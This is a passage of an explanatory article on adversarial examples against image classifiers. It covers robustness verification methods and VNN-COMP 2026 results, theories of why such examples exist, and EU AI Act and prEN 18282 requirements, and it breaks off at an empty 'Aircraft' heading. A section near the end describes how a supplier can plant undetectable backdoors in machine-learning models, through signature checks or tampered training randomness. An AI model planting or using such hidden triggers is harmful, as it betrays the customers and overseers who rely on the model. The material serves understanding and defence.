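For ℓ∞ budgets, the simplest method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. Each input can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A layer with two neurons computes

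a = x₁ + x₂

b = x₁ − x₂ + 0.7

and the network answers "cat" if a is larger than b. On the original input, a is 1.0 and b is 0.7, so the answer is "cat". Within the budget, a ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from 0.5 to 0.9. If a were 0.8 while b was 0.9, "cat" would lose by 0.1, so the intervals do not yield a certificate.

But a and b cannot take those values together. To make a as small as possible the attacker has to set x₁ to 0.4, and to make b as large as possible the attacker has to set it to 0.6. Subtracting the formulas gives

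a − b = 2x₂ − 0.7

and x₁ has disappeared. The lowest possible lead is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the answer is always "cat". Interval propagation misses this because it keeps only the range of each neuron and discards the fact that both depend on the same input. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

### Tighter bounds and complete solvers

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps formulas instead of ranges, so shared inputs can cancel as x₁ did. But most networks also apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its graph bends at zero, so no straight-line formula can match it exactly.

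CROWN therefore encloses the bend between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's value, z, lies between −1 and 3. The upper line is 0.75 × (z + 1), which equals the true output at both ends, 0 and 3. It is too high in between. At z = 0, for example, it allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0. The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. An improved version, α-CROWN, searches for the values of α that give the tightest bounds on the final scores.

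These methods may still fail to certify a picture on which the network is robust. A complete solver avoids this by splitting the problem into two cases at a neuron. If z is negative, the output is exactly 0, and if z is positive, the output is exactly z. Neither case contains a bend, so the lines fit perfectly. The solver computes new bounds for each case, sets aside the cases it has proved, and splits the others at another neuron. Given enough time, it ends with either a proof or an adversarial example.

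The solver can take too long because every split can double the number of cases. Thirty neurons whose sign is uncertain could produce more than a billion cases. Good bounds let the solver discard most cases early, but no known method avoids this growth on the hardest problems.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of these solvers compare them every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the results announced in July 2026. The main part had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Solvers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

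The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with the splitting described above. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. A deliberately simple entry that runs projected gradient descent and then CROWN solved 1,551. The main part of the competition had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

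The 94% does not mean that solvers can handle 94% of the networks people use. One vision-transformer set uses networks with only two or three layers and clean accuracies of around 60%, and its budget is just 1/255. The set with the largest image classifier (138 million parameters) contains only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only a single pixel.

Solvers are more useful for small networks with few inputs, such as those that control machines. One set of problems involves control systems described by two to six numbers and requires a proof for every state within fixed limits. Such a proof covers untested situations, whereas an image certificate covers only images close to one particular image.

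### What share of pictures can anyone prove?

An ordinary network is usually too hard to verify, so developers train networks to be easier to verify. Adversarial training reduces the highest loss that an attack can find, which may be lower than the true worst case. Interval-based training reduces the highest loss that the intervals allow, which is never lower than the true worst case and usually higher. MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, minimises a weighted average of these two losses.

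The table compares proved accuracy with an upper limit on robust accuracy. For the networks from Ladner and colleagues, this limit counts as robust every picture on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds. For the two networks from RobustBench, it is the accuracy under attack.

| Test and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
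| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, verifiably trained (2020) | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ladner and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, best adversarially trained | 93.68% | no figure | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues, MTL-IBP, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
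| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Ladner and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |

At 8/255, the solver left only 1.34% of the pictures undecided for the MTL-IBP network, so even a perfect solver could not raise the proved accuracy above 36.83%. The figure is low because training for provability produced a network that is easy to verify but not very robust. The adversarially trained network is probably much more robust, but its 73.71% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and there is no useful lower limit.

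The solver ran out of time on 14.33% of the pictures for the wider network at 2/255, so that network may be more robust than the smaller one even though its proved accuracy is lower.

Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares carefully tuned old and new interval-based methods. At 8/255, the original 2018 method reached a proved accuracy of 35.35%, and the newer MTL-IBP reached 35.27%, but MTL-IBP had a higher clean accuracy (54.18% against 50.98%). At 2/255, MTL-IBP is clearly better, with a proved accuracy of 64.54% against 55.99%. Proofs work best on handwritten digits, where the original method has a clean accuracy of 98.52% and a proved accuracy of 94.00% at a budget of 0.3.

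### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not cover changes outside its budget. A white sticker over a black area of 50 by 50 pixels makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 87, which is 75 times the radius of 1.16 calculated above. Researchers can prove robustness to other kinds of change, but often only over tiny ranges. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees.

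Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves only that a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels an unaltered panda "gibbon", a certificate for that picture guarantees that the network will also label every slightly altered version "gibbon". Proved accuracy excludes such cases because researchers know the correct labels of their test pictures, but a product in use has no such labels. An attacker who alters a picture by more than the budget allows could therefore obtain a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

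A certificate can still be useful for a picture that someone may already have altered. If the system certifies the picture it receives with a radius of 1.16, and the attacker changed the original by less than that, then the original lies within the certified distance and would have received the same answer. However, the system cannot measure the size of the attacker's change.

Many pictures get no certificate. The MTL-IBP network trained for 8/255 correctly classifies about 57 of every 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and the solver can certify about 35 of those 57. For nearly all of the other 22, an adversarial example exists. A product could refuse to answer without a certificate, but it would then reject many legitimate pictures. An attacker can also cause refusals. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change slightly shorter than R can bring the vote so close to a tie that the smoothed classifier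 abstains most of the time.

Proved accuracy on a test set may also overstate the share of new pictures that will get a certificate, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on those same test pictures. Kaulen and colleagues criticise this practice, and when they chose the settings on separate pictures, the test results were almost always worse. The practice had inflated the percentages, but the individual proofs were still valid.

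### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so the order in which a program adds them can slightly change the scores. If the proof guarantees only a tiny lead for the winning class, rounding may reverse it.

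Faults in a certifying program can have much larger effects. Brau and colleagues describe how J. Tobler and co-authors built a certifier for Lipschitz networks with machine-checked proofs that its code was correct. In the process, they found exploitable faults in the published program for GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, that program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, yet an even larger share of the digits had adversarial examples within that radius.

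If a program underestimates the Lipschitz constant L, it certifies too large a radius. A common procedure for estimating L, the power method, approaches the correct value from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too small. If L is 2 but the program stops at 1.6, every radius it reports is 25% too large. Other procedures approach the value from above, so stopping them early only makes the certificate more cautious.

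Rounding has also caused problems in the verification competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly exceeded a problem's input limits. One tool could then prove that no counterexample existed while another returned one just outside the limits, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must stay exactly within the limits, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of their reference software. If the resulting scores miss the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the example does not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't settle every borderline case, because the reference software also rounds.

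Solvers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. To catch false proofs, the competition now includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Its organisers want every solver to eventually output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

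### What later attacks cannot change

Cohen and colleagues presented certified defences as a way out of the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and attackers then break it. No later attack can disprove what a valid certificate guarantees, whatever the certificate leaves out.

Two networks from the same 2020 conference show how proved robustness differs from robustness measured by attacks. A better attack removed nearly all of the robust accuracy that Xiao and colleagues had reported for their k-winners-take-all network. The verifiably trained network in the RobustBench ranking had a more modest reported accuracy of 32.24%, but that figure was proved. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so if the proofs are valid, no future attack within the budget can lower it by more than 0.40 percentage points.

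## Is the weakness a fixable flaw or a limit of learned classifiers?

Adversarial training and provable methods both leave many pictures unprotected, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could close the gap. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier:

1. No robust classifier exists.
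2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. There is enough data, but finding it takes an infeasible amount of computation.
4. Nobody has found the right training method yet.

Theorists have proved versions of the first three, mostly for artificial problems. Other researchers have experimented on real networks to find out what an adversarial perturbation exploits.

### What does the perturbation exploit?

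Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, because in a linear model many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, come close because developers choose nearly linear building blocks to make training easier. They did not consider this a permanent limit. A large enough deep network can approximate practically any function, including one whose score stays constant around each training picture but differs between pictures, which a linear model cannot do. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

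Linearity explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why networks learn to rely on such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are useful. A "non-robust feature", in their terms, is a pattern that helps to classify real pictures but that a small change can reverse. They tested the idea as follows:

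1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class and alter the picture slightly until the network gives that answer. A picture of a dog might become a "cat", though people still see a dog.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures only.
5. Test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

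If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network would learn nothing about real cats from them. The table shows its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
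| Altered, target class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. If the rule labels every dog "cat", for example, a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs "cat" and get almost every test picture wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, over four times the rate of random guessing, so it must have learned something true about real cats from the perturbations.

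The fixed rule also answers an objection Gabriel Goh raised in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He suspected that the perturbations in the random version carry faint traces of ordinary visible features, and the published reply accepts that they can. Under the fixed rule, however, the visible features still indicate the original class, so they could only mislead the new network.

Shared non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues used a single network to make the mislabelled pictures, then trained five network designs on them. Attacks made against the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures.

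Non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms the mislabelling result, but also describes examples that do not use non-robust features, which it calls "adversarial bugs". Removing every non-robust feature might still leave these bugs.

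In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A small change to one feature may then disturb others. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the overlap changed robustness and that adversarial training changed the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on the overlap, so it remains open whether overlap causes the weakness there. They write that researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism.

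Salvatore and colleagues found that real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class vary mainly in about 10 directions, while the pictures that an undefended network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every picture, so a small change is usually enough to make the network label a picture of a dog "cat". Among the 18 networks they compared, the more robust ones had regions that extended in fewer directions.

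The measurement method may explain part of that correlation. Salvatore and colleagues made their samples by altering random noise. When a network is easily fooled, the noise needs hardly any change, so the samples stay close to noise, which varies in every direction.

### Does robustness take more data?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in which one training example is enough for an accurate classifier but not for a robust one. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using inputs of 10,000 values each. Each value averages either +1 or −1 for cats and the opposite for dogs, with random variation of standard deviation 3. The learner does not know in advance which values are which.

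A learner who has seen a single cat can use that cat's 10,000 values as weights. A new cat then scores about 10,000, give or take 1,000, and a dog about −10,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But the weights mostly reflect the random variation of that one cat. An attacker who shifts each of a new cat's values by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score can reduce it by about 12,600, making it negative. If the learner averages 100 cats instead, the random variation largely cancels and every weight is close to +1 or −1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, so the classifier still recognises the cat.

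Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs extra training examples to be robust in this problem. For a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. They also found a problem where robustness needs no extra examples, because every value is exactly +1 or −1 and a classifier can undo any small shift by rounding its input first. Handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, resemble this second problem more than photographs do.

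Their experiments suggest that CIFAR-10 has too few pictures to train a robust classifier. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified all its training pictures correctly but only 47% of the test pictures. The later gains from millions of synthetic pictures also suggest this.

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. Montasser independently proved part of the result slightly earlier. The theorem concerns how many examples guarantee success on the hardest possible data, for a given family of two-class classifiers. It doesn't contradict the result of Schmidt and colleagues, because their problem is unusually easy for an ordinary learner, so robustness can require many more examples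 there without exceeding the general guarantee.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains a classifier on every possible selection of the training examples and takes a majority vote. Fifty examples already allow more than 10¹⁵ selections. A random sample of selections, each made by tossing a coin for every example, can be enough, but each run must still find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes under attack on its selected examples, and adversarial training only approximates this. The theorem also guarantees only a result close to the best classifier in the family, and the best one may not be very robust.

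*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows, for another idealised kind of problem, that more data cannot remove all the error under attack. Part of the error shrinks as the data grows, but the attacker's changes make the rest unavoidable.

### Is there always an adversarial example nearby?

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for limits that follow from geometry alone. On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere plus a strip reaching 0.1 past the equator covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same hemisphere and strip cover more than 99.9999%, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. For any other region that covers half the sphere, at least as much of the surface lies within 0.1 of that region.

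Now suppose a classifier answers "cat" on less than half of the sphere. It gives other answers on at least half, so practically every point is within 0.1 of a point it doesn't label "cat". If pictures of cats were spread evenly over the sphere, almost all of them would have an adversarial example that close, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

Real pictures fill a cube instead, since each value lies between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for ℓ2 changes in the cube. For any class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube, take a random picture of that class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that it has an adversarial example within ε, is at least

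1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density of pictures spread evenly over the whole cube. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread, since random pixel values look like noise. Suppose cat pictures filled a smaller cube that covered half the range of each of the 3,072 values. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee unless ε exceeded about 18, more than 35 times the usual ℓ2 budget for such pictures. Real cat pictures are probably far more concentrated than that.

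Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their bound for the cube is also weak for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength. More pixels do not in themselves make classifiers more vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels doubles all ℓ2 distances, and so doubles the change needed to fool the best possible classifier.

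*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that such arguments fail if natural images lie far from the boundaries between classes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) similarly concludes that theory alone cannot settle the question when each class occupies a small region. A robust classifier would also need those regions to be far enough apart.

Some theorems avoid assumptions about photographs by studying networks with random weights, as in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. These theorems show that the weakness is typical of such networks, but training could still remove it.

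### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data is sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a two-class problem where this happens. The inputs of both classes form the same bell-shaped cloud in most directions, but the classes are far apart in a few hidden directions, so a classifier that used those directions would be robust. However, the hidden pattern is designed so that averages over the data are almost the same as for an ordinary bell curve.

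Most learning algorithms, including gradient descent, rely on such averages. Finding the robust classifier this way takes a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of input values. A simple linear classifier separates the classes easily, but a small change to the input makes it misclassify.

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) then constructed a problem that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Both problems are artificial, and neither proof shows that natural photographs are hard to classify for the same reason.

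### Is detection any easier?

Rejecting altered pictures looks easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector works up to 8/255. That means it accepts an original picture and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within 8/255. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that works up to 4/255:

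1. Run the detector on the picture received. If the detector accepts the picture, give its label.
2. If not, search all pictures within 4/255 of the one received until the detector accepts one, and give that label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original picture, which is within 4/255 of the one received. If the search finds a different picture, that picture is also within 4/255 of the one received, and so within 8/255 of the original. The detector accepts it, so its label must be correct.

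The search is infeasible for a real network, so nobody could use this classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and researchers do not know how to make classifiers more robust even with unlimited computing time per picture. A claim that a detector is robust should therefore seem about as surprising as a claim that a classifier is robust to perturbations half as large.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

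A detector can pass the check and still be weak. Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector passed because it implied a robust accuracy of 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier reached, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

Tramèr's theorem needs no assumptions about the pictures and applies to real detectors, unlike the theorems about data, geometry and computation. But it does require a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The size of a sticker does not obey it, so the theorem does not cover detectors of sticker attacks.

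### Evidence that the weakness can shrink

People recognise photographs easily and are seldom fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn take this as evidence that robust classifiers exist. Tramèr goes further and infers that some efficient natural process must produce such classifiers. Both arguments assume that human vision would also withstand attacks designed for people.

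More data, larger networks and better training have also raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 44% to about 75%. If those figures hold up against future attacks, much of the original weakness at this budget was a fixable flaw. The remaining errors might come from too little data, too little computation, poor methods or pictures that become ambiguous when altered. The theorems cannot show which of these causes are responsible, because they concern idealised data and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs.

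### A robust-looking model with a planted weakness

Even a training method that made networks perfectly robust would not protect a customer from a dishonest supplier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied suppliers who plant a backdoor, a secret way to change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves loans. The supplier then sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

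One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The supplier adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, this component overrides the model's answer. If the signatures are secure, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

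This construction works for any model, including the deep networks that companies use, but an expert who examines the network's parameters might notice the component that checks signatures.

Another construction also withstands that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for simple networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. Even someone with all the parameters and training data cannot efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained network, if certain problems used in modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so an outsider who learns the pattern can use it too.

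Backdoors of this kind limit what anyone can prove about a finished model. If a perfectly robust network has a backdoored copy that no efficient test can distinguish from it, then no efficient, error-free program can certify the robust network. Every input to the copy has an adversarial example, so such a program cannot certify the copy. If it certified the original, it would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two.

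Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, however the supplier trained the original. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging over noisy copies of an input neutralises a backdoor triggered by changes that are small compared with the noise. But a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes.

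Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since the supplier can build the signature version so that gradient descent leaves it untouched. Backdoors planted only through the training data are probably easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that such backdoors can be undetectable, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that they lack cryptographic protection.

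A customer could instead demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data. That proof would also have to cover the random numbers the program used, because a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone.

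## What do laws and standards require of a component that can be fooled?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names adversarial examples and requires some AI systems to be resilient against them. That duty does not apply yet, and the technical standard meant to explain how to meet it is still a draft. Aircraft and cars have separate rules, and much of the remaining guidance is voluntary.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

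Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for deciding who gets a loan. These systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, it must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. These attacks include inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion") and tampering with training data or pre-trained components.

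Article 15(5)'s references to circumstances and risks point to a duty to protect the system as well as its situation calls for, not to prevent every successful attack. If one successful attack were enough to show that a system is not resilient, nobody could lawfully sell a high-risk image classifier in the EU, since attackers can fool every known one. The article sets no norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so nobody can tell from its wording whether a robust accuracy of 60% would be enough.

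The words "where appropriate" also let a provider decide against a particular defence. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as cybersecurity, and adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A hospital supplier could reasonably argue that this loss of accuracy is not justified for a scanner that attackers can hardly reach. The argument would be much weaker for a camera system that identifies people who may not want to be identified.

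The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds a product around a public model is therefore responsible for that model's mistakes too. Under Article 13, the provider must also tell users what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the system reached in testing.

A provider who buys a component may not know enough about it to test it properly. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, though most free, open-source components are exempt. This could give the provider grounds to ask for the component's parameters and run a white-box test. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, breaches of this duty can now lead to a fine.

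### Many of the models that attackers have fooled are outside it

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as identifying people at a distance, selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

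Neither annex covers an ordinary spam or phishing filter, and the Act's introductory recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components. Annex III also exempts face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. The best-documented evasion by criminals involved phishing pages and face checks of roughly this kind. By contrast, the loan-approval model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example of a planted backdoor would be high-risk.

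Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I. Only a few articles of the Act apply to AI systems in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. EU institutions must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules for those products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into Section B as well. The European Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those of the AI Act, and these new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit how Article 15 applies where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

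The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### The start date has moved

Article 15(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to the products in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and to member states not having set up the bodies needed to assess products.

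Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company starts selling an easily fooled system in November 2027, Article 15(5) will not apply to the system the following month. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are supposed to supply the detail. A company may show compliance with the Act without following their standards. But if it follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard on cybersecurity would therefore largely settle what "where appropriate" means in practice.

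CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the draft of that standard. It has the number prEN 18282 and dates from May 2026. It takes a provider through the following steps:

1. Describe the system, the assets that need protection and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
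5. Choose measures against those risks.
6. Test the system.
7. Document all of this.

The clause on evasion has a heading for each of the five verbs in Article 15(5). For a camera system that identifies people, prevention might mean adversarial training, and detection might mean looking for suspicious patterns on glasses or clothing. The operator could respond by asking a guard to check, and the provider could resolve the problem by retraining the network. "Control" is defined separately and covers measures that limit the consequences of an attack, such as a rule that one camera's identification is never enough to open a door.

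The clause on testing covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. For adversarial attacks, the provider has to identify the relevant ones, design and run the tests, and account for what the attacker knows. The failures of published defences showed how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The clause ends with acceptance criteria, and the draft's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

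### What the draft does not promise

CEN and CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures in the draft do not guarantee protection against every attack. The aim is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. They also note that techniques for securing AI are more mature for some types of system than for others. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

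This flexibility is hard to avoid. A strict requirement for robustness certificates would exclude almost every large network, since solvers can handle only small ones and smoothing covers only small changes. But the flexibility makes the standard's effect depend on who reads the justification. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Systems that identify people are the main exception. If their provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved for this work, must assess the system. Smaller companies may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

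The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but the definition doesn't specify how small or by what measure. Its definition of model evasion has no size limit and covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A criminal who crops a company's logo on a phishing page is therefore evading the model, however large the crop. A provider who tested only small pixel changes would miss some of what the draft calls evasion.

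The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk is also hard to apply. It combines the size of a loss with the probability of the incident that causes it. Insurers can estimate the probability of a fire from past fires, but there are hardly any recorded incidents involving computed adversarial examples. One provider could cite this lack of records as a reason to accept the risk, while another could treat the same attack as likely because it is easy to carry out.

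The draft also lists no "normative references", which are other standards a user must follow to comply. A provider can therefore follow prEN 18282 without using the international standards for measuring a neural network's robustness.

### Where the draft stands now

The draft went out to the national standards organisations for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026), Germany's standards organisation, took comments until 15 July. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers less than eleven months before the rules for Annex III apply. That date may slip, since CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards, in April and August 2025.

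According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Following the draft standard prEN 18282 does not yet give a presumption of conformity, and its text may still change.

The draft standard prEN 18282 may change less before publication than the people who commented on it would like. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. The drafters then deal with the enquiry comments after publication, in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary. If they use it for prEN 18282, the first published version could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

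### NIST's assessment of the defences

NIST's 2025 terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes attacks and defences for people who write standards and practice guides. It is voluntary and creates no legal requirement, and a company that followed it could not cite it in court as proof that it had met a legal standard.

Of the many defences against evasion, Vassilev and colleagues identify three types that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which includes the bound-propagation methods described earlier. Most of the limits they name have also been covered already, such as lost accuracy, heavy computation and guarantees for only some inputs. Another is that formal verification does not support every operation developers use. They consider building a model that is both accurate and resistant to evasion an unsolved problem.

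For encryption, NIST can name an algorithm and a key length, and an inspector can check whether a product uses them. No institution can name an algorithm for classifiers in the same way, because the proofs available for classifiers are weaker than those in cryptography. Even adversarial training is a family of methods whose results depend on the data, the network and the attack used during training.

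Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system is for. The organisation that uses the system, or a regulator, therefore has to decide.

### Aircraft

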